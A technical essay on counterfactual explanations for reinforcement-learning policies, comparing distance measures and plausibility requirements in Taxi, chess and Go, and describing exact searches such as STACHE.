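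Chemists often avoid the matching problem by using fingerprints. A fingerprint is a row of bits that record which small fragments a molecule contains. The usual similarity score divides the number of fragments that both molecules contain by the number that either contains. If two molecules have 50 distinct fragments between them and share 40, they score 0.8, a distance of 0.2. This is quick to compute, but different molecules can have the same fingerprint and so a distance of 0.

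### Counting actions

None of these distances depends on how the environment works. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, point out that two states with similar factors can be many actions apart, while states that look different may be only a few actions apart. They therefore score a sequence of actions that leads to an altered state by its length. They call this criterion reachability and combine it with two others in their search. The corresponding distance from s to s′ is the length of the shortest sequence of actions that leads from s to s′, or infinity if there is none.

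One can check the figure of eighteen on the Taxi map. A wall separates the second and third columns in the top two rows, so the shortest route from Red to Green is two squares down, four across and two up, or eight moves. Picking up the passenger at Red, driving to Green, dropping the passenger off and returning to Red therefore takes at least 1 + 8 + 1 + 8 = 18 steps. This assumes that the taxi may drop a passenger at a landmark other than the destination. Gymnasium's notes on an optional setting imply that it may, because they cover the case where the taxi drops a passenger at the starting landmark and then picks them up again.

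The table compares four distances from the example state. All seven altered states are flips for a competent policy.

| Altered state | Hamming | Hybrid | Gower | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi one square south | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Taxi two squares east | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 6 |
| Taxi at Yellow | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Passenger in the taxi | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Passenger at Green | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 18 |
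| Passenger at Yellow | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | impossible |
| Destination Red | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | impossible |

Because of the wall, the square two to the east is six actions away, which no formula based on the factors alone can reflect. A passenger cannot be waiting at Yellow with the taxi back at Red, because dropping the passenger at Yellow completes the delivery and ends the episode. No action changes the destination. The example state has 13 minimal flips under the Hamming distance, seven under the hybrid distance, two under Gower's distance and three by number of actions (taxi one square south, taxi one square east, and passenger in the taxi).

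The number of actions needed to get from one state to another can differ from the number needed to get back. The taxi can't undo a delivery it completed in one action, and a chess player can't put back a captured piece. So anyone who uses this count has to say which state comes first, and the count doesn't meet Parreaux and colleagues' definition of a distance function.

A more serious limitation is that counting actions measures only how long it would take to reach a state from the present one. A Taxi episode starts in one of 300 equally likely states, which include both the example state and the same state with the passenger at Green. The altered state was therefore as likely a starting state as the real one, yet it is 18 actions away. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish between "had your income been higher, you would have been approved" and "if you increase your income, you will be approved",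 and their method is meant for the second kind of statement. The time needed to move the passenger is irrelevant to someone who wants to know which part of the present state led the policy to pick up.

If the environment involves chance, the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other has to be an average, or the number needed to arrive with a given probability. The results can then depend on details of the software. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) report that version 4 of Taxi corrects the rain option, which had not worked as documented, so an average measured with rain in version 3 may not hold in version 4.

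### Comparing rewards and consequences

Bisimulation metrics compare what can follow from two states. In an environment without chance, such a metric satisfies

d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × d(sₐ, tₐ) )

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, sₐ is the state that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later differences. One computes the distances by setting them all to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. If the next state is random, the last term compares the two distributions over next states, using the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

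In the Taxi example, if the taxi moves one square south, picking up earns −10 instead of −1, so the two states are at least 9 apart. If the destination changes from Yellow to Green instead, the first five rewards are the same whatever the taxi does. The rewards can first differ at the sixth action, if the taxi picks up the passenger, drives four squares south and drops them off at Yellow. That drop-off earns 20 in the original state and at best −1 in the altered one. With γ = 0.5, the distance is less than 2, because no pair of rewards differs by more than 30 and γ has halved any difference five times by the sixth action. By this measure, changing the destination is a much smaller change than moving the taxi one square. This fits the trained policy that Elashkin and Grumberg examined, which still picked up under three of the four destinations.

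The answer depends heavily on γ, however. With γ = 0.9, changing the destination to Green gives a distance of more than 12.

Two states at distance 0 yield the same rewards for every sequence of actions, so a policy can't improve its results by acting differently in them. A flip at a very small bisimulation distance is either a choice between equally good actions or a sign that the policy reacts to something irrelevant, such as the taxi's colour if the state included it. This makes the metric attractive for debugging, but computing it requires the rewards and transitions of the whole environment. Taxi has about 125,000 pairs of states to compare, and chess has far too many. The metric also takes the maximum over all actions, including those no sensible policy would take. The 9 points in the example come from an attempt to pick up a passenger who isn't there.

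### How the choice of factors changes the ranking

A distance over factors also depends on how the analyst divides the state into factors. In Taxi, the analyst could replace the passenger's landmark with the passenger's row and column (plus a marker for "in the taxi"), or keep the landmark but record the taxi's position relative to the passenger, which is arguably what matters for picking the passenger up. The table shows how much this choice can matter by giving the hybrid distance from the example state under each description.

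| Altered state | Standard factors | Passenger's row and column | Taxi relative to passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi one square south | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger at Green, taxi still at Red | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Taxi and passenger both at Green | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Under the standard factors, moving the passenger alone is a much smaller change than moving both. With relative positions, moving both is the smaller change, even though the states, policy and formula are the same in each column. Re-encoding can also add meaningless states. For example, encoding the passenger's position as a row and column allows 25 waiting places, but only four of them are landmarks.

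Chess has several natural encodings. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) uses networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Their input represents the pieces as 12 binary grids, one for each player's pieces of each type. One could also use a factor for each square, or a factor for each piece that gives its location. The Hamming distances are as follows.

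| Change | By square | By grid of zeros and ones | By piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a knight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace a knight with a bishop | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move a knight to an empty square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Capture a piece with a knight | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In chess, if we compare two positions square by square, replacing a knight with a bishop is a smaller change than moving the knight, because it alters one square instead of two. If we compare them piece by piece, moving the knight is the smaller change, which is closer to how players would describe it.

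Besides the current board, the network's input includes whose turn it is, castling rights and the seven preceding positions, for a total of 10,752 numbers. Hammersborg and Strümke observe that such a network could respond differently to the same position depending on how the players reached it. If an analyst moves a knight only on the current board, the seven older boards still show it on its old square, so the input implies that the knight has just moved to its new square, perhaps illegally. Moving it on all eight boards avoids this but changes 16 numbers instead of two. An analyst who reports "one piece moved" should say whether the piece was moved on one board or all eight.

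### Learned distances and circularity

Instead of choosing factors and weights by hand, one can train a network g that turns each state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between the lists:

d(s, s′) = ‖g(s) − g(s′)‖

This works even when nobody knows how to weigh the factors against each other. It assumes that training has put similar states close together, in whatever sense of "similar" the training task rewarded. For example, a network trained to predict the next screen of a game may barely represent a small object that decides the game. The distance also has no natural unit, so "0.37 apart" is harder to interpret than "one square changed".

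There is a further problem if g is part of the policy under explanation, or if the distance comes from the policy's outputs. Take the extreme case, in which the distance is the total difference in action probabilities:

d(s, s′) = Σ over actions a of |π(a | s) − π(a | s′)|

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions and favours the first by 51% to 49%. A state where it favours the second by 51% to 49% is at distance 0.04, even if every factor is different. A state where only one factor is different, but the policy gives the second action 95%, is at distance 0.92. The search returns the state at distance 0.04. This explanation shows only that the policy narrowly prefers the other action in some state.

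Internal features cause a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a Taxi network has not learned to distinguish a passenger at Red from one at Yellow. Its internal features are the same for both states, so the distance between them is 0 and there appears to be no change. With a distance over factors, an analyst can see that the passenger has moved and that the policy wrongly fails to respond. Internal features also hide the opposite mistake. If the network responds strongly to an irrelevant detail, its features for two states that differ only in that detail are far apart, so the search ranks the most revealing flip last.

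In both cases, the explanation measures the policy against a standard that comes from the policy itself. The value difference metric has the same problem when it is computed from the model's predictions instead of real outcomes. A bisimulation metric avoids the problem if it uses only the environment's rewards and transitions, but some versions weight actions by how often the policy takes them, which partly reintroduces it. Training a separate embedding helps, but if the training data are recordings of the same policy, the embedding will contain little information about states the policy never visits.

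Distances computed from the policy's own features show which states the network represents in similar ways, and this may be what a developer wants to know. However, the closest state in the network's representation is not necessarily the one that requires the smallest change to the input. Whatever distance guided the search, listing the factors that changed lets a reader judge the size of the input change directly.

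### Chess positions that look alike

Two chess positions can look similar, differing in only two of 64 squares, but have different outcomes under correct play. If White has only a king on e4 and a pawn on e3, Black has only a king on e6, and it is White's turn, the game is a draw. If the black king is on e7 instead, White wins by moving the king to e5.

Hammersborg and Strümke argue that this is typical. In their view, moving even one piece changes the nature of a position more often than not, so it isn't clear how to alter a position and keep it "close" to the original. They conclude that explanation methods based on altering the input are unsuitable for chess, and they train a network to hide the pieces that a chess model doesn't need. They base the claim about positions on the nature of the game and did not measure how often it holds.

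Their objection applies most directly to methods that judge how important a piece is by altering the board many times and averaging the effects, because those methods need the altered boards to be comparable to the original. A counterfactual explanation requires less comparability. For example, "White would have advanced if the black king had been on e7" is useful to know about a policy because the one-square difference matters. The objection does rule out treating a short distance between two boards as proof that they called for the same move.

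In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether a language model reacts to a slightly different board or relies on a generic story. Parfenova shifted a king or a pawn in 25 chess puzzles, keeping each position legal, and compared the model's move before and after. The move changed in 96% of the altered positions, and the move with the highest probability changed in all of them, which suggests that the model reacts to the board.

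They don't show that the model is too sensitive to small changes, because the best move may have changed as well. Parfenova says that the alterations were not meant to preserve the original solution. The model may even have had to change some of its answers. For example, if it first answered by moving the king from e5 to e6 and the king now stands on d5, the same answer is illegal. In their Go experiments, Lan and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding only stones that made no real difference to the position.

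Sampling noise could also be a cause, because a language model usually draws its answer at random. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the moves for Parfenova's main tests, gave a legal move only 51% of the time and the puzzle's solution 8% of the time, so its choices may not be very stable even when the position is unaltered. Noise is less likely to explain the result for the highest-probability move, since finding that move doesn't require a random draw. Checking the 96% would require asking the model about each unaltered position several times. Most of the effect would come from the board if the move changed in 10% of those repeats, but hardly any would if it changed in 90%. Running a chess engine on both versions of each position would then separate the cases where the best move stayed the same from those where the model was right to change its answer.

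## What makes an altered input plausible, and why it matters

An altered input can be very close to the original and still be impossible. Taking the black king off a chessboard changes one square out of 64, but no real game contains the result. The word "plausible" covers at least four different requirements:

- A *well-formed* input follows the rules that one can check by looking at the input alone. A chessboard, for example, must have one king a side and no pawns on the first or last row.
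- A *reachable* state can arise through legal actions, either from a start state or from the present state. A position with all 32 pieces is reachable from the start of a chess game, but not from any position after a capture.
- A *likely* input turns up reasonably often in the data that the policy meets. Two chess players may legally advance their kings on the second move, but they hardly ever do.
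- A *coherent* alteration changes linked factors together. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of advice to get a Master's degree that leaves the person's age unchanged.

An input can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A chess board with a white bishop on g5 and all eight white pawns on their starting squares is well-formed, but no game leads to it, because the pawns block the bishop's way out. The Master's degree example is likely but incoherent. As Gajcin and Dusparic point out, there are probably people of the same age who have the degree, so the altered input looks normal. But this person can't get the degree without growing older. Coherence depends on what changed, so one can't judge it from the altered input alone.

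The table applies the first three senses to the Taxi example, in which the taxi and the passenger are both at Red and the destination is Yellow.

| Altered state | Well-formed | Reachable from a start state | Reachable from the present state | Met by a competent policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi one square south | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Destination Green | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Passenger aboard, taxi in the bottom right corner | yes | yes | yes | no |
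| Passenger waiting at Yellow | yes | no | no | no |
| Passenger's place coded as 5 | no | no | no | no |

A passenger bound for Yellow boards at Red, Green or Blue, and no shortest route from there to Yellow passes through the bottom right corner, so a competent policy never carries this passenger there. But an agent that learns by trial and error starts out driving more or less at random, so it may well have met this state during training. Whether the state counts as likely therefore depends on whether the data come from training or from running the finished policy.

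### Requirements for reinforcement learning

Gajcin and Dusparic list seven properties that researchers want from counterfactual explanations in general. Three are validity, proximity and sparsity (few changed factors). The other four relate to plausibility: the explanation should change only factors that the user can change, stay close to real data, respect causal links between factors, and come with a sequence of actions that leads to the altered input.

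They then revise the list for reinforcement learning. The rules of an environment can fix a factor, such as the position of a goal, even if no developer marked it as unchangeable. Causal links are easier to respect than in a loan application because the environment already contains them. Linked factors change together automatically if the state is altered only by taking actions. Closeness to data is harder to assess, since an agent learns from its own experience and there is usually no existing dataset to compare with. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with Gajcin, adds that recording the policy's runs only partly solves this, because those runs are unlikely to contain the altered situation if an explanation changes the agent's goal.

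Even for ordinary classifiers, there is little agreement on what "close to real data" means. Some methods Gajcin and Dusparic reviewed measure the distance to the nearest recorded input, others measure how densely recorded inputs fill the path from the original, and others train a generative model on the data. Of the fourteen methods they tabulate, seven address closeness to data in some form and only four address causal links.

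Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a shorter list for reinforcement learning: validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. It treats plausibility and reachability as separate items. It also counts two kinds of state as reachable, those the agent could get to from its current state and those it would be in now if it had acted differently, or if chance had gone differently, in the past. For example, a taxi that slipped sideways in the rain could have been one square over, so that state is a fair comparison even if getting there now would take several moves.

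The second kind matters because requiring an input to be reachable from the present is too strict for many questions. The AIhub interview illustrates the stricter view with a chess example. Someone asks when moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move, and the answer is a board that looks much like the present one but can't be reached from it by legal moves. Gajcin objects that this gives the user no advice they can act on, which is true but, as with counting actions, matters only to someone who wants advice.

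### Three claims behind the demand

The case for requiring plausibility rests on three claims:

1. Training doesn't constrain a network's output on off-distribution inputs, so a flip there may say nothing about the network's normal behaviour.
2. People can't interpret an impossible state.
3. Advice that nobody can follow is useless.

The three claims support different requirements for an altered input. The claim about training supports requiring that the input be likely, the claim about interpretation supports requiring that a reader would recognize it as real, and the claim about advice supports requiring that the change be coherent and reachable from the present. Someone can accept one claim without accepting the others.

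### What training leaves open

In Taxi, for example, training doesn't constrain the policy's outputs for the 100 states in which the passenger has already arrived. With six actions to choose from, 6¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁷⁷) deterministic policies act identically in the other 400 states and earn the same rewards. The earlier flip that changes the destination to Red produces one of these 100 states, so the policy could do anything there without affecting its rewards.

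How much such a flip tells us depends on how the policy works. If the policy is a table with one entry per state, training never updates the entries for impossible states, so a flip there reflects only their initial values. A neural network computes every output from the same weights, so its response to an impossible state depends on what it learned from the possible ones. Suppose a Taxi network still picks up the passenger when the passenger and the destination are both at Red. This suggests that it picks up whenever the taxi and a waiting passenger share a square, without comparing the passenger's location with the destination. We can't test this on possible states, because picking up is correct for each of the three destinations that can occur.

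One flip of this kind is weak evidence, since another network with the same training might respond differently. A developer can check by training several networks from different random starting weights and giving each the impossible state. If they all respond the same way, something in the training or the network's design determines the response; otherwise, the flip is specific to one network.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why the problem is worst for inputs with many factors, such as images. The training data fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and training examples from different classes are usually far apart. A search for the nearest input with a different output will therefore probably stop at an input unlike any in the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. Freiesleben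 expects less trouble with small, structured inputs, because the links between factors are simpler and changing only a few factors often leaves those links intact.

### Flips with no link to the training data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how often unreliable flips occur near real inputs. They call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model's output stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the new output but which contains no correctly classified training example. Because they can't check every point on a path, they approximate it with a chain of small steps. For discrete inputs, the natural equivalent is a chain of single-factor changes.

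For each test input, Laugel and colleagues found the nearest correctly classified training example from another class and sampled many points within that distance of the input. They then grouped the points that changed the model's prediction into connected clusters and checked whether each cluster connected to a training example, widening the search where necessary. They used random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) and, on one dataset, a support vector machine, another standard classifier.

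| Dataset and model | Test inputs with an unjustified flip nearby | Average share of nearby flips that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The danger looks larger in the middle column than in the right-hand one. On the Iris data, two inputs in five had an unjustified flip nearby, but a search was very unlikely to return one. Laugel and colleagues also ran three existing explanation methods on the worst inputs, where more than a quarter of the nearby flips were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, depending on the method and dataset, and at least 94% were justified on the reoffending data.

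These datasets were small tables, and none of the models was a neural network or a policy, so the percentages don't carry over to chess or Go. The definition also has problems with discrete inputs. In the staircase example, the two "on" settings differ in both switches, and flipping just one switch from either setting turns the light off. If the training data contain only one of the "on" settings, the other is unjustified, even though the model classifies it correctly. A justified input can also be impossible. If a chess policy plays the same good move after someone removes a king from a training position, the kingless board counts as justified because a single change connects it to real data.

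### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model make a mistake. Wachter and colleagues described it as a counterfactual by another name, and solving the minimization problem they use for explanations can also produce adversarial examples. They did see a difference in plausibility, since adversarial examples often come from "impossible worlds".

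Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. An image classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For a given image of a 3, one counterfactual is the most similar image that the classifier labels a 9, and that image really does show a 9. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve the attacker.

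For a policy, the "right class" becomes the right action. In the Taxi example, if the taxi is moved one square south of the passenger and the policy drives instead of picking up, its action has changed and is correct. If the destination changes to Green and the policy drives away from the waiting passenger, its new action is a mistake, so the altered state is also an adversarial example. If the destination changes to Red, no action is right, because the episode should be over. Freiesleben allows for unrealistic inputs that have no true label. By these definitions, such an input can be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

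Requiring altered inputs to be plausible doesn't separate explanations from attacks. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs that the model hasn't seen, and that completely meaningless inputs tend to lie further from the original input. A search restricted to realistic inputs can therefore still return a state in which the policy chooses a bad action. Someone who wants to understand the policy should know whether the new action is sensible or a mistake, which requires some independent judgement of the right action.

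### Irrelevant stones in Go

Lan and colleagues had to supply that judgement for Go, a game in which the programs they tested were stronger than any human. They used an examiner, the program KataGo with its largest network and 800 simulations of look-ahead per move, to estimate each side's chance of winning. Their attack then worked as follows:

1. Take a position from a recorded game in which the target program chooses a good move. A move counts as good if playing it leaves the examiner's estimate within 15 percentage points of the estimate for the position.
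2. Add one stone, or one of each colour, in territory that already belongs to one of the players. Each stone must be "meaningless", which means that it changes the estimated win rate by at most 10 points compared with passing.
3. Let the target program choose a move in the altered position. The attack succeeds if this move costs at least 50 points of win rate.
4. Confirm that the original move is still good in the altered position and that the new move would have been bad in the original one.

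The last step rules out the possibility that the extra stones changed the best move. Three amateur players also checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after discussion. They could see that the new move was a losing one in every case when the target was a network without look-ahead, but in only 70% of cases when the target looked ahead, because its mistakes were subtler.

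The 58% success rate mentioned earlier, for KataGo with 50 simulations, comes from Lan and colleagues' summary of their attacks on games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. Their detailed results give 58% for a different failure, in which KataGo badly misjudged who was winning. KataGo chose bad moves in 68% of the games when up to two stones were added, and in 21% when one was added. There were only 19 games, so 58% is 11 of them and 68% is 13. A game also counted as a success if the attack worked on any one of its positions, and the search for bad moves tried about 90,000 altered positions per game on average. The results therefore show that a small change to some position could cause a serious mistake in most of these games, but not that a typical irrelevant stone would have caused one. They apply to 2022 programs with little look-ahead, and more simulations generally made the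 attack harder.

The altered positions are well-formed and reachable, since the extra stones are legal moves. They are unlikely, because a competent player wouldn't waste a move on settled territory in the middle of a fight. Anyone who accepts only likely inputs would discard them, yet they helped Lan and colleagues notice that the programs relied too heavily on the most recent move, which in these positions was an irrelevant stone. In one example, the network found the right move when its input showed a relevant stone as the latest move. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the altered positions' success rate against its network alone fell from 84% to 58% for one extra stone and from 100% to 89% for two.

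KataGo's blunders near these positions show part of the input that its normal play depends on, even though the off-distribution argument is correct that they don't describe how it normally plays.

### Whether people learn more from plausible examples

The claim that people can't interpret impossible states has some support from psychology. Freiesleben cites research by Ruth Byrne that people who imagine how things might have gone differently tend to avoid highly improbable changes. However, this research concerns alternatives people imagine themselves, and they may still understand an improbable one that somebody else presents. Whether people can interpret an impossible state also depends on what makes it impossible. Most people would understand "the taxi tried to pick up a passenger who had already arrived". A chess player who sees a board without a black king can tell what is missing, but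 can't say what White should play, and so has nothing to compare the policy's move with.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible explanations help people learn. In their online game, players fed a pack that began with ten aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree converted this diet into a growth rate between 0 and 2 that multiplied the size of the pack. Under the rule behind the data, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Players didn't know this rule, but after every second round they saw how their last two diets could have been changed to produce better results.

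Kuhl and colleagues showed one group the closest diet that would have done better, and showed the other only diets from the tree's training data, which was the study's definition of plausible. They expected the second group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74, with 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group, after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

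The closest group did better. Its packs grew significantly faster and were significantly larger in the last two rounds, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, though the difference averaged over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.11). The groups took similar time to choose and gave the explanations similar ratings. Although the closest group became better at feeding the aliens, it did only about as well as the plausible group when asked which plants mattered. The closest group classified 2.9 of the five plants correctly and the plausible group 3.2, and only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing.

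Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes may seem more plausible, since psychologists have found that people judge an alternative more plausible the more it resembles what happened. Larger changes may also take more effort to understand. Either explanation would make sense here, because the plausible group saw larger changes to its diets.

The result is good evidence that restricting explanations to recorded inputs doesn't automatically help people. It is much weaker evidence about impossible states, because the game contained none. To make the two kinds of explanation differ, Kuhl and colleagues trained the tree on a random sample that held at most a third of the combinations in their full data. The missing diets were as legitimate as the rest, and newcomers to an alien zoo didn't know which diets were normal. The game also couldn't test the worry about off-distribution outputs,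 because the tree that produced the explanations also determined how fast the pack grew, so even an artefact of its training was true in the game. Compounding also affects the differences in the last rounds, since each round's growth multiplies the pack from the round before.

### Advice that somebody can follow

Advice has to be possible to follow, but an explanation serves as advice only if the person who receives it can act on it. A loan applicant can change some of the entries on the form. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a similar case in StarCraft, a strategy game, where a player asks why the agent didn't attack and learns that attacking would be best after building an army. In many uses of reinforcement learning, though, the person who asks is only watching. For example, a passenger may ask why an automated taxi turned left without intending to change anything about the road.

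When a counterfactual is meant to advise someone, they should be able to reach the altered input from where they are now, with the linked factors changing as they go. The input's likelihood is a poor substitute for this requirement. The Master's degree example would pass a check based on data, although the person can't follow the advice as stated. A chess plan that almost nobody plays can still be good advice, provided that the moves are legal and the opponent can't prevent it.

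### What a plausibility check can hide

Wachter and colleagues defended ignoring causal links on the grounds that it can help expose mistakes. The same defence applies to ignoring plausibility, because a developer may need implausible inputs. When two factors always change together in real data, no real input can show which of them the policy uses. For example, the chess network receives the current board and seven earlier ones, and a developer has to make the boards inconsistent with each other to tell whether the network is responding to the current position or to how it arose.

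Freiesleben's account of adversarial examples includes a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has. Suppose she has three, and hardly anyone in the bank's records has five. A check for likely inputs would reject the altered application, and the search might instead return one with a higher salary. The applicant would get sensible-looking advice, but the bank wouldn't learn that the number of pets affects its model's decisions.

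A plausibility check can also carry over the biases of its data. Suppose a bank used to turn away self-employed applicants under 25 before they could fill in a form. Its records contain none of them, so a check based on those records treats every such applicant as implausible. The model might approve a self-employed 24-year-old who earned £2,000 more, but the search would skip that answer and suggest a salaried job. The explanation would then repeat the old policy even if the model had not learned it.

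A similar problem arises when a check rejects rare states, such as those with a probability below one in a million. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours, so if there are many such states, it could meet one of them far more often than once a day. For a vehicle or a medical device, these may be the states in which the policy's behaviour matters most.

Even a coherent alteration can mislead. If an explanation raises a person's education and age together, the reader may conclude that the model uses age, even though age changed only to keep the example realistic. Freiesleben makes the same point about altered inputs that are not as close as possible to the original, with an example in which an unnecessary change of gender looks like a reason for the decision. To avoid this, an explanation can report which smaller combinations of the changes are enough to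 flip the decision. Finding them requires running the model on each combination, which takes little compute when only a few factors change.

### Matching the sense to the purpose

The table sets out which requirement suits which use of an explanation.

| Purpose | Suitable requirement | What it would be a mistake to require |
|---|---|---|
| Advising someone what to do next | reachable from the present, and coherent | likely |
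| Explaining an action in normal operation | likely in the states the finished policy meets | reachable from the present |
| Finding out whether a model uses a factor | well-formed | coherent |
| Looking for states an opponent could exploit | reachable from a start state | likely |
| Testing behaviour in rare emergencies | reachable from a start state | likely |

An opponent is a special case because they choose the state. The irrelevant stones in Go almost never appear in ordinary games, but they would appear in every game against someone who knew that they worked. Against an opponent, the altered inputs that matter are the ones the opponent can bring about. In Go, opponents can place only their own stones, so an attack that needs one stone of each colour works only if the program wastes a move placing the other stone.

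Some requirements are easier to check reliably than others. A short program can test whether a chessboard is well-formed, and Taxi is small enough to list every reachable state. It can be hard to determine whether a chess position is reachable from the start of the game, and any test of likelihood depends on the data and the chosen threshold. If no test for the right requirement is available, it is more informative to report both the nearest flip and the nearest one that passes whatever check exists. A large gap between the two means that the explanation depends on the check as well as the policy.

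## Exact search under explicit rules

An exact search finds the nearest altered input that changes the output and guarantees that no nearer one exists. The value of this guarantee depends on the rules, which must define what counts as one change and which altered inputs are allowed. One way to search is to run the policy on altered states in order of increasing distance until the action changes. The other is to translate the model and the rules into a logical or numerical problem and give it to a general-purpose solver.

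### Searching outwards from the original state

STACHE, the method of Elashkin and Grumberg, works outwards from the original state. It needs a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, but it doesn't need the policy's weights. Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart under the hybrid distance, which means one step on an ordered factor or one change of category. The full search goes as follows:

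1. Put the original state in a queue.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and run the policy on it.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its neighbours at the back of the queue, except those that have already been there.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a flip and don't explore beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then keep the recorded flips that are closest to the original.

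The region shows which changes leave the policy's output the same, and the flips around its edge show which changes alter that output. For large state spaces, Elashkin and Grumberg also give a truncated version that stops after checking every state as close as the first flip.

The search finds the nearest flip and any ties. Suppose the nearest flip is at hybrid distance ρ from the original state. Changing each differing category once and moving each ordered factor one value at a time towards its new value reaches that flip in ρ steps. Each step adds exactly 1 to the distance from the original, so every state before the flip is closer than ρ and cannot itself be a flip. The search therefore expands all of these states and reaches the flip after ρ steps. The same argument applies to every other flip at distance ρ.

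Elashkin and Grumberg's own proof relies on the order in which a breadth-first search visits states and assumes that this path exists. The path requires every combination of factor values to be available, because the search must be able to visit each intermediate state.

By the same argument, the truncated version is a brute-force search in order of distance. No state closer than ρ is a flip, so the search has to run the policy on every state within that distance. The full version takes more computation because it maps the whole region, however far that extends.

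The search needs a different queue if the distance has steps of different sizes. Under Gower's distance, for example, changing a category in Taxi is four times as large a step as moving the taxi one square. STACHE treats two states as neighbours only if they are the smallest possible distance apart, so it would never change the passenger or the destination. The search can reach these changes if it treats all states that differ in a single factor as neighbours and always takes the closest unexplored state next.

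### Regions in Taxi and MiniGrid

Elashkin and Grumberg compared three Taxi policies from different stages of training. With the taxi and passenger both at Red and the destination at Yellow, the untrained policy drove north into the wall. Its region had nine states with no obvious connection, and single changes led to arbitrary actions. The half-trained and fully trained policies both picked up the passenger and had the region of three states that differ only in destination.

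For the trained policy, the full search runs the policy on 22 of the 500 states, three in the region and 19 around it. The truncated search runs it on only ten, the original state and its nine neighbours, seven of which are flips. The new actions also make sense. With the taxi one square south, the policy drives north, back to the passenger, and with the passenger at Green, it starts south to get around the wall.

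In the second Taxi state, the taxi is in the top row, second column, the passenger is at Yellow, and the destination is Green. The half-trained policy tried to drive north, although the taxi was already in the top row. Any single change to the state altered its action, so its region had only one state. The fully trained policy drove south, and its region had 125 states, a quarter of the state space. It kept driving south for many combinations of passenger location and destination as long as the taxi stayed in the upper part of the grid.

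One of the closest flips from this state changes only the taxi's position and makes the policy drive west. If the policy never wastes a move, the taxi must be one square further south, because walls block a westward move from the other two neighbouring squares. From there, going west or south first gives an equally short route to Yellow, so the flip shows how the policy breaks a tie. This is useful to know but reveals little about what the policy needs.

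Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions of actions that require precision, such as picking up, and enlarges those of ordinary driving. They base this on one state of each kind, so the pattern is plausible but not established. Region size alone is also a poor measure of skill, because a policy that drove south in every state would have a region of all 500 states but never deliver a passenger.

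Elashkin and Grumberg also tested an agent in an empty 6 by 6 MiniGrid room, where it has to reach a goal square. In one state, the agent moved forward and the region contained 16 states, which formed a corridor along its path. The closest flips shifted the agent one square sideways, after which it turned to line up with the goal again. In another state, it also moved forward, but the region contained only two states, and moving the agent up one square made it turn right. They call this action brittle. They also found cases where the agent would have turned into a wall had it been facing another way, a fault that ordinary evaluation had not revealed.

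### Targeted flips that the search misses

STACHE's guarantee covers only untargeted flips. Suppose someone asks why the Taxi policy picks up rather than drops off. Among the states where dropping off is correct, the nearest has the taxi at Red with the passenger aboard and Red as the destination. It is two changes from the original state, so a search would have to go through one of two states:

- the passenger is aboard and the destination is still Yellow, where the policy drives;
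- the passenger is waiting at Red and the destination is Red, where the policy probably does something other than pick up, since its region contains only three of the four destinations.

If both states are flips, the search records them and stops there, so it never tries the drop-off state. In general, it misses a targeted flip whenever states with a third action surround the region on that side.

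The remedy is to expand every state, whatever action the policy takes there, and to stop only at a state where it takes the action in question. For the drop-off question, this means running the policy on at most 39 states, the number within distance 2. On a chessboard, this takes a lot of computation if the action in question is rare, because the search has to cover every board closer to the original than the answer is.

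### How a plausibility check breaks the guarantee

The closest flips can include impossible states. In the pick-up example, one of the seven has the passenger waiting at Yellow, which is already the destination.

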